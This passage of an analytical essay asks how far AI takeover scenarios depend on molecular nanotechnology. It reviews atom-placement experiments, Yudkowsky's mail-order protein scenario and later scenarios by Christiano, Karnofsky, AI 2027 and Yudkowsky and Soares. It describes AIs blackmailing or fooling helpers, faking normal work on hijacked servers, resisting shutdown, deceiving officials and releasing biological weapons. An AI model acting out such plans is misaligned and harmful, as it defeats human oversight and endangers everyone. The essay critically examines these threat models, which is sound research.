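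The largest carbon pattern is an X of nine pairs, or 18 atoms. The four-carbon chains are more interesting because the researchers made them by adding carbon to carbon already in place. This is a first small step towards building in three dimensions, which Moriarty had found missing.

Bond strengths alone predicted these outcomes poorly. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the carbon pair bonds very slightly more strongly to the tool than to the silicon, so the pair might well have come away with the tool, as it did in the 2004 simulations of diamond. But on the prepared surface it nearly always stayed on the silicon. The researchers' more detailed simulations, which follow the tool's approach and withdrawal, predict both that result and the four-carbon chain. On bare silicon, where the calculated bond strengths are nearly the same, the tool often tore out a silicon atom instead. The researchers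 raised the success rate from 54 to 93 per cent by changing the surface while keeping the same tool.

A 93 per cent success rate is excellent for a laboratory but far below what an assembler needs. If each placement succeeds or fails independently, all four carbon steps in the table would succeed together about 70 per cent of the time, and a run of 100 placements at 93 per cent would be error-free about once in a thousand tries. Drexler wanted an error rate of one in a trillion. The perfect record for removing silicon doesn't demonstrate that reliability either, since 163 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2 per cent. Operators can correct some mistakes, as Blue and colleagues did when they removed a stray silicon atom left behind by one operation, but every repair takes time.

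Speed is a bigger problem. Freitas wrote in his patent that the tools of the early 2000s needed minutes or hours for each operation, and that useful ones would have to take seconds or less. Cowie and colleagues report no speed, but their procedure requires a new image after every approach. A single tool placing one carbon pair a minute, day and night, would need about 950 years to place the billion atoms that Drexler allowed for a replicator. His assembler was supposed to place them in 17 minutes. Millions of tools working in parallel could close that gap, but CBN uses one at a time.

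All of this work is on silicon. The Collaboration's website, last updated in December 2026, still describes the first controlled placement on diamond as a goal. CBN hopes to sell the technology and keeps the data behind the 2026 study of bare silicon private, so it would be valuable for an outside laboratory to repeat the study.

### Other ways to place atoms and molecules

An older technique, atom-scale lithography, also begins with silicon under a layer of hydrogen. As Barrera and colleagues describe it, an operator uses a current from the microscope tip to remove chosen hydrogen atoms, then lets in a gas whose molecules react only at the bare spots. Researchers have used this technique to make transistors that depend on a single atom. But the molecules land at random angles, and precise placement has worked for only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic. These are enough for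 some quantum devices, but a general-purpose factory would need far more.

In DNA origami, researchers design DNA strands that fold themselves into cubes, spheres or flasks. They give up control over single atoms, but a test tube can produce vast numbers of these shapes at once. One team has used a DNA device against tumours in mice, as titotal notes. The National Research Council committee that reviewed Drexler's proposal in 2006 thought self-assembly was feasible for simple materials but unlikely to produce complex objects in quantity, because the chance of a mistake grows with the number of parts.

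### How much a better researcher could have saved

The Collaboration was a small project, so its failure is weak evidence about what a large one could do. Even with the Nottingham grant, its work was worth only about $800,000 a year, less than Freitas's minimum for the opening phase. By contrast, CBN's 2025 paper has sixty authors.

Some of the lost time looks avoidable. The Osaka experiment and the ease of cleaning silicon were public knowledge before 2008, so a better planner might have started with silicon and saved the ten months. CBN removed a similar delay by engineering. Its researchers first tried to shape crystalline silicon probes inside the microscope, which took from a few hours to a month and often failed. They then made probes on chips, which they could clean with five minutes of heating and reuse at least a dozen times. A superintelligence might have thought of using chips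 on the first day. It is harder to see how it could have learned each operation's failure rate without hundreds of trials, unless its simulations were much more accurate than today's. The computing power needed for accurate quantum calculations grows quickly with the number of atoms.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, argued in the comments on titotal's post that the main question is whether a million superintelligences could succeed within a few years, which the history of human research doesn't answer. He guessed a 50 per cent chance of some kind of very powerful nanofactory, but only about 5 per cent that it would be made of diamondoid. He expected progress to be limited by experimental data or computing power rather than by a shortage of clever ideas. titotal gave self-copying diamondoid factories at most a 10 per cent chance of being possible even in principle. Both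 admitted they were guessing, but they were nearly certain that some self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria could exist.

They disagreed most about laboratories. titotal expected the AIs to rely on hired people working at human speed, or to spend years building an automated laboratory, which would itself need people. Kokotajlo thought that AIs directing human hands would not be limited to a human pace, and that an automated laboratory might take less than a year, or a few years at most. But he assumed that the AIs had an obedient nation to serve them. titotal asked why AIs with that much control over people would still need nanotechnology.

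## The mail-order protein scenario: how nanotechnology became the standard step

In the scenarios that made nanotechnology a familiar part of AI takeover stories, the AI starts as a program with an internet connection and no nation under its control. It uses nanotechnology to gain power over the physical world. In the best-known version, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI orders proteins from a commercial laboratory and gets an unsuspecting person to mix them.

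### From separate danger to tool

In the 1990s, many of the people who took superintelligence seriously were transhumanists, who hoped that technology would overcome ageing and other limits of the human body. They argued on a few email lists, the best known of which was Extropians. Its contributors included Yudkowsky, then a teenager; Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University; and Nick Bostrom, later a philosopher at Oxford. Drexler's ideas were common knowledge in these circles, so people could mention an assembler with little explanation.

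Yudkowsky at first treated nanotechnology as a danger in its own right. In 1999, at about twenty, he guessed that it would arrive no later than 2010. He thought someone was almost certain to misuse it, and he wanted superintelligence to come first. His forecast was far too early, since in 2026 the best laboratories are placing carbon atoms on silicon two at a time. That error is a reason for caution about his later estimates of how quickly nanotechnology could be developed, although a wrong guess about human progress doesn't settle what a superintelligence could do.

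In the blog post *Total Nano Domination* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he also predicted that nanotechnology would lead to dangerous AI, because someone with enormously powerful molecular computers would use brute force to create a hostile one. In the mail-order scenario, the AI comes first and invents nanotechnology.

### Five links in a week

The scenario comes from Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He was answering the objection that an AI is no great threat because, however fast it thinks, it can act only as fast as the human hands it directs. He asked readers to imagine a human civilisation locked in a box, able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. Its people would devote all their ingenuity to finding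 the quickest way to build faster arms. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person would be in the same position, with more than 19,000 years of thinking time in each week. The obvious choice was the molecular arms Drexler had proposed, which in theory could perform a million operations per second.

Yudkowsky then described "one imaginable fast pathway" to them, which has five links.

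The AI starts by solving protein folding. A protein's chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. The AI has to work backwards from the jobs it wants done to the chains that will do them, which takes more than predicting the shape of a given chain. The proteins also have to work together in a complicated reaction. Yudkowsky's timeline allows no time for any of this, because it starts when the AI becomes able to solve the folding problem.

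It then emails its designs to laboratories that make DNA and proteins to order. Some advertised a 72-hour turnaround at the time, so this step takes about four days, including a day for the courier. The step assumes that the laboratory makes the molecules correctly and that nobody there questions the order.

While the laboratory works, the AI looks for a person it can pay, blackmail or fool into receiving the vials and mixing them under specified conditions. This search need not add any time. But the helper has to follow the instructions accurately, and the AI has no other way to handle the materials.

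Once mixed, the proteins assemble themselves into a primitive machine that works in liquid. Like a ribosome, it builds things according to instructions, which Yudkowsky suggested might be sent as patterns of sound from a speaker attached to the beaker. He allows no time for a failed batch. If the first design doesn't work, the AI has to order again, and at four days an order, twenty rounds would take 80 days.

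Finally, the crude machine builds a better one, and so on until the AI has molecular nanotechnology. Only about three days of the week remain for this and for the assembly in the beaker. Yudkowsky describes none of the machines in between. Drexler hoped to make this transition from soft machines to stiff ones in stages, and Richard Jones called it completely unclear.

Most of the week is therefore delivery time. The design work happens before the week begins, and the hardest engineering has to fit into the last few days. Yudkowsky presented the scenario as just something he had thought of, not as a forecast. He said that an AI with thousands of years to think might find a better one, and that he couldn't say what it would be: "I do not know. I am not that smart." He had already warned readers that every added detail makes a story less probable, even though people often find detailed stories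 more convincing.

He gave so much detail because the alternative was to describe nothing. He thought the gap between people and a superintelligence might resemble the gap between wolves and people, and a wolf can't understand how a gun works. But nobody can write a detailed story about methods nobody can understand, so he used nanotechnology, which was about the most powerful thing he could describe that had engineering calculations behind it.

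### What the AI gained from it

Yudkowsky called the AI's goal rapid infrastructure, meaning the ability to change the physical world quickly and on a large scale. The mail-order route would require only one helper, who wouldn't need to know what the vials were for. The important steps would happen in a beaker, so the AI wouldn't need a factory that satellites could photograph or workers who could talk to the press. Once it had self-copying machines, it could act at its own speed. It wouldn't need what Yudkowsky called "marching robot armies or blackmail or subtle economic coercion", because its victims would have lost before they knew there was a conflict. It would also no longer need people to run the power stations, so it could survive killing everyone.

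Yudkowsky's blog post *Total Nano Domination* adds an economic argument. It compares a group that had nanotechnology with Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team built tools in the 1960s to make its own work more productive. However good Engelbart's software became, he would still have had to buy chips and electricity from other companies, and he could not have improved either. A group with assemblers could make both from the atoms in its environment, which Yudkowsky calls "an unlimited supply of perfectly machined spare parts". It could improve every stage of its own production and keep the gains, while everyone else continued to trade and share their gains with one another.

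A commenter replied with much the same worry as Smalley's, that not every bond a builder might want is possible or useful. Yudkowsky wrote in the post that self-copying nanotechnology was very advanced and that nobody would have it at first. He expected cruder versions to come before it, and thought human developers might take a long time to work through them. The mail-order scenario compresses this development into its last few days.

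### Hanson's doubts

The post was part of a debate with Hanson that ran on the blog Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI improving itself explosively.

Hanson doubted that manufacturing would shrink enough to be hidden. Large plants can often make each unit more cheaply. When a plant processes bulk materials, its throughput grows roughly with its volume, while the cost of its machinery grows roughly with its surface area, so a plant with a thousand times the throughput costs only about a hundred times as much. Producers also rely on skilled workers and often don't know exactly how they achieve the quality they do, so nobody could simply write the method down for a machine. Hanson pointed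 out that an AI would find it harder to build its equipment undetected if production stayed in big plants.

Yudkowsky thought that an AI with good social skills could invent a cover story or offer a bribe. Most laboratories already ordered their proteins from other firms, so one more order would not arouse suspicion. Hanson replied that taking over the world might need "more than a few mail-order proteins". Yudkowsky asked why, since ribosomes are fairly general molecular factories that can copy themselves. Hanson said he was only pointing out how much intelligence the story required. A week-old AI that had done nothing visible except order some proteins would have to know how to turn them into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's combined.

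But ribosomes build only proteins, and the final step needs a far tougher material. Hanson's last remark identifies the main difficulty, though it doesn't show that the plan would fail. An AI without a laboratory would have to use published research and its own calculations to learn how thousands of untested molecules behave together.

The week in the mail-order scenario is easy to confuse with another one in the debate. Hanson took Yudkowsky to be claiming that an AI could go from unimportant to unstoppable in about a week. He estimated this growth at more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, one roughly every three hours. Yudkowsky answered that such a rate made sense only for the final stretch, after the AI had nanotechnology. Before that, he expected some years of ordinary development, followed by an improvement of between a hundredfold and a millionfold. In a later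 post, he wrote that his main argument would work just as well if the rise took two years.

The difference between a week and two years matters a good deal for physical bottlenecks, because in two years people could notice strange orders, inspect laboratories and switch machines off. It may hardly matter for an argument about whether AI will become far more capable than people. Yudkowsky's answer also shows how much of the speed came from nanotechnology. If assemblers turn out to be impossible or slow to develop, the last stretch of growth has to come from ordinary factories and is limited by how fast they can expand.

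### A burdensome detail

By 2013 the scenario was so familiar on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had founded, that a newcomer asked why it had become so common. The newcomer, a user called leplen who was finishing a doctorate in computational materials science, raised the question in *For FAI: Is "Molecular Nanotechnology" putting our best foot forward?* (leplen, 2013). FAI stands for friendly AI, meaning AI that would be safe and good for people.

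The post was mainly about persuasion. leplen was fully convinced that an AI smarter than people could take control of the Earth, and found it hard to think of objections to building one, but molecular nanotechnology seemed much less certain. Adding it to the story was what LessWrong's users called a burdensome detail, one that makes an account more vivid but less likely to be true. leplen thought it also made the cause less credible. Phrases such as "cracks protein folding", which left out all the physics, set off "every crackpot alarm" for leplen, and a reader who met the argument about nanobots first might dismiss everything else as science fiction. leplen was nervous about showing the literature to colleagues.

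leplen saw no need to run that risk. An AI could take over by "less magical means", such as manipulating people, rigging elections, making friends and killing enemies, if it were only somewhat cleverer and more determined than a typical human leader.

Yudkowsky replied that Drexler's *Nanosystems* covered the physics in great detail and that people had already had this discussion. leplen answered that the point might be settled for Yudkowsky but not for his audience, and that materials scientists never mentioned the idea in their seminars. Several commenters found this evasive. They said leplen had accused others of ignoring the physics, then changed the subject to public relations when shown a technical book. The criticism was partly fair, since leplen had not read *Nanosystems* and admitted having no firm opinion on whether it was right. But most specialists have not accepted the book,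 so it is weak support for treating the step as obvious.

Other commenters defended the example. One quoted the physicist John Cramer, who said that nanotechnology would turn any manufacturing problem into "essentially a software problem". That explains why people who expected brilliant software found the idea so attractive. Another thought the example was a good teaching tool for people who insist that a computer can do nothing without human help. A third pointed out that if an AI really would turn to nanotechnology, leaving it out to please sceptics could lead people to prepare for the wrong danger. One commenter objected to leplen's less magical route, arguing that manipulating people looks to us like the easy way to power because human minds specialise in dealing with other humans, but an AI might find chemistry easier.

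Commenters in the thread also examined individual steps in the scenario. One calculated that the highest note people can hear has a wavelength of about 7 centimetres in water, and asked how such a long wave could control anything molecular. Others answered that a microphone can be far smaller than the waves it detects. The sound would only have to carry a message to the machine in the beaker, not push atoms into place.

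The protein-folding step was more difficult to defend, because finding a protein that folds into a desired shape looks computationally much harder than predicting how a given protein folds. The best reply was that a designer can stick to the easy cases. A method that predicted only 1 per cent of proteins correctly, but identified the ones it couldn't handle, might still offer enough useful shapes, much as programmers stick to writing code they can understand.

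The most serious objection came from a commenter who had tried to make a career in molecular nanotechnology from about 1997 to 2003. The commenter wrote that Drexler had the physics right, but that Yudkowsky's claims about how easily an AI could build such machines went well beyond anything Drexler had said. The commenter also asked whether Drexler had ever implied that the crude machine in the beaker would work without a great deal of trial and error. Someone replied that evolution had managed by trial and error and that an AI would make fewer mistakes. That may be true, but every mistake in this scenario delays the AI by days.

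### A lower bound

The most common defence in the thread was that nanotechnology was only one of many examples. One commenter had always read Yudkowsky as saying that the AI would invent some powerful new technology or use an existing one in a new way. Another said the example set a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. On that reading, the argument requires only that nanotechnology or something equally powerful be possible.

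Bostrom made the same point in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the scenario to a much wider audience. He reproduced Yudkowsky's five steps and observed that only the molecular design requires superhuman skill. People talk gullible strangers into following simple instructions every day, and a human thought of the whole plan. Bostrom also described a takeover in which the AI prepares in secret, spreads a few self-copying devices around the world in undetectable amounts, and then strikes everywhere at once. He wrote that any concrete scenario can at best give a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently a superintelligence could reach its goals, since the AI might find a shorter path.

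Yudkowsky returned to the idea in 2022 in a list of reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is a revised edition of that list. He called the mail-order route his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful AI would do it. The first three steps are the same as in 2008. The mixed proteins now form a first-stage nanofactory, which builds the real machinery, which in turn builds "diamondoid bacteria" that run on sunlight and copy themselves from elements in the air. The bacteria spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and strike on a timer. He no longer gave a schedule. He noted that critics used to ask how he knew that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and that he heard this less often after AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

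The reasoning behind a lower bound is sound, provided the example it rests on is really possible. If a tourist with a map can find a way across a city in an hour, a taxi driver will need no more than an hour. But if the tourist's route crosses a bridge that is on the map but was never built, we can't use it to judge how long the driver will take.

*AGI Ruin* gives one lower bound on what nanotechnology could do and another on what a superintelligence could do, and the evidence for them differs. Yudkowsky says that detailed analysis has established the first, evidently referring to work like Drexler's, whose calculations are about finished machines. For the second, he treats the mail-order route as the least that a superintelligence could manage, but calculations about finished machines can't show that a beaker of proteins would ever lead to them. The gap between the evidence and the claim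 is even wider for the outdoor diamond replicators he chose in 2022.

The example is also part of Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin* that people will have only one chance to get a dangerously capable AI right. One of his tests of dangerous capability is whether the AI could build a nanosystem, either with permission or by paying someone to help. Nanotechnology is also his standard example of a task that an AI can't learn by failing a million times. If building a nanosystem takes a long series of laboratory trials, an AI with bad intentions might give itself away before it succeeds. His argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology alone, because his other tests include whether the AI could build something smarter than itself on computers it had hacked.

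### Multiplying the links

The charge of burdensome detail can be put in numbers. Suppose that each of the five links has an 80 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that the whole chain works is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

The plan is about twice as likely to fail as to succeed, even though each step sounds likely. If each step had a 60 per cent chance of working, the whole plan would work only about 8 per cent of the time.

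Defenders accept the arithmetic but say it doesn't give the chance of a takeover, because the AI isn't committed to one plan. "If one path is blocked, you choose another", as Yudkowsky wrote in the 2008 chapter. Suppose the AI has two independent ways of completing each link, each with an 80 per cent chance of working. A link fails only when both ways do, which happens 4 per cent of the time, so the chain succeeds with probability 0.96^5, or about 82 per cent. If the AI instead has three independent plans, each as likely to fail as the original, at least one of them works about 70 per cent of the time.

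While defending the idea of a sudden jump in AI's intelligence, Yudkowsky had argued to Hanson that a list of possible explanations sounds weaker than a single detailed story but is more likely to contain the truth. He quoted the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who noticed that lawyers avoid telling a jury that the defendant killed for money or love or revenge.

Repeated attempts help with some steps more than others. An AI that one laboratory turns down can try another, and it can approach many possible helpers, though each approach adds to the risk that someone will call the police. But whether a soft protein machine can build a stiff one in a reasonable time doesn't depend on which laboratory or helper the AI finds. If there is a 30 per cent chance that it can, the AI's overall chance of success is at most 30 per cent, however many plans it tries, unless at least one of them avoids this step.

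Some defenders in the 2013 thread were confident that such plans exist. One suggested that a superintelligence would have thousands of ideas that sound impossible to us and would need only one to work. A sceptic compared this to a financial adviser who recommends buying lots of lottery tickets. Enough unlikely ideas can together give a good chance of success, but nobody in the thread could say how many ideas there were or how likely each was to work.

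The alternatives that people can describe in detail, such as leplen's manipulation and rigged elections, are much more likely to be physically possible. But they need many more people than one helper with a beaker, take longer, and are harder to hide.

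## Takeover scenarios that leave nanotechnology out

Several writers describe takeover scenarios that rely on slower means than nanotechnology. The AIs in them use computers, money, human helpers and ordinary machines, many of which people hand over willingly.

### Losing control through ordinary use

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted the usual picture of a powerful AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. His essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slow decline in human influence that could end in a sudden breakdown.

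The decline begins when companies and governments give AI systems goals that are easy to measure. A police force might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. The systems improve by trial and error, and eventually meet these goals by hiding police failures and discouraging complaints. Christiano expects much the same in business, investment and law-making. People get richer for a while, but human reasoning has less and less effect on events, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

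The breakdown comes from AI systems that have learned to seek influence. Training can't easily remove them, because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence. They behave well for as long as that helps them gain it. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes a few automated systems to fail, those failures cause others, and people can't recover because too much depends on the machines. The breakdown could also happen quietly. Generals might issue an order that their automated forces ignore, then try to respond and be ignored again.

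The AIs in this account hardly need to build anything before taking control, because people have already connected them to companies, government offices and weapons for good commercial and military reasons. The speed of the takeover therefore depends mostly on how quickly people automate. Christiano said he would be scared even with several years to prepare.

Carl Shulman, who also studies the risks of advanced AI, complained in the comments that the essay misled readers into thinking it involved no robot armies. A Vox article had described it that way. Shulman argued that any effective army would by then be robotic, so people could not win a fight against the AIs even if they united. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of the breakdown. But he expected people to lose control before robots could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than losing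 a clear-cut war. He guessed that the robots would take over perhaps a year or so later. That guess assumes extremely fast technological progress, and he didn't say how many robots it would take or who would make them.

Another commenter asked why the most influential AIs would allow a breakdown, since they would have the most to lose and could police one another. Someone replied that many Chinese military commanders became warlords at about the same time in the early twentieth century without much coordination. The objection has some force against the breakdown scenario, which requires many systems to stop cooperating at once, but none against the slow decline.

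### Three hundred million workers without hands

In a 2022 post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky summarises the older case, in which a superintelligence hacks, persuades and invents its way to power, and says he thinks many readers will find it convincing. He then argues that AIs no cleverer than people could also win if there were enough of them.

Training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Adapting figures from a forecasting report by Cotra, Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 basic operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing used for training would therefore be enough to run a single copy for

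10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

or about 300 million years. Its developer could instead run 300 million copies for one year. That is over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. If the copies earned money and rented more computers, there could soon be billions of them.

People could still switch the computers off, so the AIs would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a site where they could safely run servers and factories. They might recruit human allies with money, lies, threats or honest promises of good treatment later. The allies would buy the property in their own names, making it hard for the authorities to see what was going on. Alternatively, the AIs might take over their own developer's servers and fake the signs of normal work. From a secure site they could design weapons, build military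 equipment and help manufacture robots with hidden back doors. Eventually governments might hesitate to attack the site, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few human-level AIs. He quotes Shulman's description of it as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", and thinks it could be even more dangerous in some ways, because the first AI to escape would have plenty of computing power available.

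He asks readers who doubt that software without a body could be dangerous to imagine a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. The comparison works well for hacking, fraud and persuasion. It also exposes a weakness in the argument from numbers, because three hundred million engineers on another planet could design a factory quickly but would have to hire people here to build it. Extra copies of an AI add thinking, which is no longer the bottleneck once the plans are ready.

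Karnofsky expects that AIs would already be operating many robots, vehicles and weapons for their owners, which would narrow this gap. His argument makes it plausible that AIs could eventually acquire the physical means to win, but he gives no timetable or production figures, so it is unclear whether that would take months or decades.

### A million robots a month

AI 2027, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a fictional history of the following few years that gives dates and quantities. It has two endings. In the one where the race continues, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using an AI that its own safety researchers suspect of working against them. That AI designs a successor that is loyal to it and is superintelligent by December 2027.

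In the scenario, this was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. If takeover means gaining control over that future, the AI has achieved it before it owns any robots, by running its developer's computers and becoming the trusted adviser of senior officials. It could attempt an open coup, but it waits and builds instead, because people have nuclear weapons and stronger physical forces and could probably still switch it off.

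The build-up starts in 2028. The American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own military that the other country is developing terrifying weapons. Both governments create special economic zones where they waive most regulations. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI come to work there for very high pay. The AIs manage them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, explaining in detail how to build the factories. Most of the new capacity goes into making more capacity.

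By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month, about twenty times the current output of robotic arms, which Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* puts at roughly 570,000 a year. By the scenario's estimate, the zones' economy would double in about a year if they had to supply themselves, and faster while they can trade with everyone else.

In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace deal under which a jointly designed successor replaces them both. The people who sign it don't know that the successor serves the AIs' goals. Late that year the zones run out of room, and new ones open around the world. By early 2030 robots and factories fill all the zones and large parts of the ocean. For about three months they spread around human settlements. In mid-2030 the AI releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone, and drones hunt down the survivors.

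The scenario bases the speed of this build-up on the Second World War, when car factories switched to making tanks and aircraft. It assumes that superintelligent managers could convert factories about five times as fast, but describes this estimate as very uncertain. Using existing factories avoids some of the delay of building new ones.

The notes to AI 2027 also compare a car factory's output with its own weight. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes 750,000 vehicles a year at about two tonnes each, or 1.5 million tonnes. Judging by the weight and floor area of the Empire State Building, the plant itself probably weighs well under a million tonnes, so it produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But the plant makes cars rather than more factories, and it depends on mines, steel mills and parts suppliers whose weight the calculation leaves out. AI 2027 accepts that the robot economy would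 at first depend on human mines, and expects the AIs to have opened their own by the time the economy outgrew those.

As another check, if output doubled every year from a million robots a month at the end of 2028, the zones would have made about 32 million more by mid-2030. The authors say economic growth in their story accelerates about thirtyfold, which implies a doubling time of seven or eight months. At that rate, the total would be about 46 million, or one robot for every 180 people.

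In this scenario, compliant governments let the factories spread, and biological weapons do most of the killing. The AI needs the robots to replace the human workforce afterwards. The ending depends on whether tens of millions of robots, however well designed, could run an industrial system that now relies on billions of people. If they couldn't, the AI would still control the world's governments, but it would have to keep human workers alive.

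*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), a follow-up by the scenario's authors, concludes that the scenario was somewhat too fast and estimates that AI has progressed at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the pace described. Stretching the whole schedule evenly from April 2025 would move the killing from mid-2030 to between early 2031 and late 2032. But the estimate mostly reflects software, computing and revenue, which are weak evidence of whether factories would be delayed by the same proportion. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), which recommends that governments delay superintelligence until 2040, supposes that it would otherwise arrive in 2030, more than two years later than in the earlier scenario.

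The August update also accounts for the time needed to retrain an AI whenever researchers improve its algorithms, which the group's earlier model had ignored. These are careful forecasters, and they overlooked this delay in the part of the problem they know best. A forecast that also covers mines, factories and shipping could leave out many more.

### What the 2025 book leaves out

The second part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story about an AI called Sable. Sable escapes from the company that made it, finds human helpers and later releases an engineered disease.

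In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say they deliberately gave the AI in this story no general ability to build things with atomic precision, either with ribosomes or by mechanosynthesis. This rules out both the first and last steps of the mail-order route. They argue that humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if no technology offered an immediate win, so the book doesn't need to include such a technology.

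But they haven't given up on nanotechnology. They still think a superintelligence would most likely find something at least as powerful, and they write that it "probably will have an utterly overwhelming technological advantage". The change is therefore partly in presentation, and close to what leplen had asked for in 2013. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes MIRI as believing that the public is tired of cautious messages and may respond to a clear and uncompromising one, so the change wasn't part of a general effort to sound moderate.

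The physical side of Sable's story has received less attention than Sable's mind. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists the sources behind a video retelling, including a set on how realistic the story is. The sources in that set cover sudden jumps in ability, resistance to shutdown, scheming and biological risk, but none is about factories or robots.

None of the other authors announced a change of mind about whether nanotechnology is feasible either. They made their arguments depend less on it, but didn't call it impossible. Karnofsky presents the older argument as sound but unnecessary. Christiano doesn't discuss nanotechnology, though he says that very fast AI progress would bring his expectations closer to the traditional picture. AI 2027 even suggests that a robot economy might eventually resemble a new kind of algae that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans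 in two months.

### Whether a new mechanism weakens the conclusion

When titotal published a history of diamondoid research in 2023, one reader replied that an AI wouldn't need diamondoid machines because highly engineered bacteria could do the job. Another reader thought this was too quick and told a story about Alice, a passenger who repeatedly insists that her ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. When an expert explains why the boilers are fine, Alice replies that the ship will still sink because it will hit a sandbar. She could be right, but the other passengers should be a little less confident in her prediction, since she had so often given the boilers as the reason.

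A third reader objected that the prediction had always been sabotage in general, and that exploding boilers were only one answer to people who kept asking how anyone could sabotage a ship. The storyteller had a good reply. If everyone who expected sabotage chose the ten clearest ways to do it, and all ten turned out to be impossible, that ought to lower anyone's confidence in the prediction. The failure of one method should therefore lower it too, by a smaller amount.

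How much doubts about nanotechnology should lower the estimated chance of takeover depends on the other methods. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that nanotechnology would let a superintelligence take over and, independently, an 80 per cent chance that some other route would. The chance that at least one works is 90 per cent. If someone reads about the failed diamond experiments and cuts the figure for nanotechnology to 10 per cent, the total should fall only to 82 per cent. But if the other routes together had just a 30 per cent chance, the total would fall from 65 to 37 per cent. People who say the conclusion never depended on one mechanism are therefore right only if they have good separate evidence for the others.

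If the people who favoured the nanotechnology example were too optimistic about the chemistry of diamond, they may also be too optimistic about robot factories. This concern applies more to Yudkowsky, who used nanotechnology as his standard example for years, than to Christiano or Karnofsky, whose arguments appeared before titotal's post and never depended on nanotechnology. Yudkowsky had already written in 2008 that an AI would look for another path if one were blocked, so he didn't invent that answer to escape criticism.

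A related complaint is that no evidence could count against such a flexible prediction. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, wrote that one would expect a book with Yudkowsky and Soares's title to be full of evidence, and that it isn't. All three work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics tell them their work will destroy the world. A commenter on a copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the idea that only empirical evidence should count, and said that Yudkowsky had anticipated this move in his writing on "logical rudeness".

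Logical rudeness is an awkward concept for the commenter to choose, because Yudkowsky's own example is a person who starts to lose an argument about one reason for a belief and switches to another reason without conceding anything. By that standard, a defender of the takeover argument may switch from nanotechnology to robots, but should first admit that the case for nanotechnology has weakened.

The commenter is right that an argument can be good without an experiment behind it, and nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would defeat humanity. But many steps in a takeover story can be tested separately. CBN's work shows how often a tool puts carbon atoms in the right place, and anyone will be able to check at the end of 2028 whether factories are making a million robots a month. AI 2027 grades its own predictions in public, which is a good answer to the charge that takeover stories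 can't be falsified, at least for its own version.

Dropping nanotechnology mainly changes how fast and how secret a takeover would be. Like the mail-order scenario, the newer scenarios support the claim that an AI could win, but they involve years of visible construction or of people gradually handing over control. Someone who accepts them in place of the old one should become much less confident that a takeover would be quick and hidden, even if their overall estimate of the danger barely changes.

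Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the 2025 book, argues that such details matter because even mildly different takeover stories call for different research and policy. For example, the value of restricting AI in most of the world depends on how quickly a hostile AI could multiply its machines. Suppose a restriction leaves the AI with a tenth of the machines it would otherwise have started with, so that it needs 3.3 extra doublings to catch up. If its machines double every week, the restriction delays it by about 23 days. If they double every year, the delay is more than three years, enough time to pass laws, inspect factories and change course. That time is much less useful if the AI is already advising the people who would have to use it.

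The table compares the scenarios by the four kinds of bottleneck.

| Scenario | Experiments | Skilled actuators | Production capacity | Dependence on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like* | Hardly any before control is lost | Machines that people have already automated | Grows through ordinary business | People hand over control themselves, over years |
| Cold Takes | Some, to develop weapons | Hired people, then robots | Starts at a secure site and expands; no timetable | Allies buy property and rent servers |
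| AI 2027 | Laboratories in the special zones | Workers following AI instructions, then robots | A million robots a month by the end of 2028 | Officials until the end; workers until robots replace them |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Part II | Some, for an engineered disease | Human helpers at first | No general atom-by-atom manufacturing | Helpers needed after the escape |

Experiments are a smaller obstacle here than in the mail-order scenario. But three of the four accounts include biological weapons, and an AI planning to use one would need some way to know that it worked.

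## Protein structure prediction: how far computation replaces experiments

An experiment is usually the surest way to learn whether something works, but an AI might sometimes be able to calculate the answer instead. Protein folding is the best-known test of this because people argued about it before the outcome was known. When Yudkowsky published the mail-order scenario in 2008, critics doubted that even a superintelligence could calculate a protein's shape. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which was far from superintelligent, largely did so.

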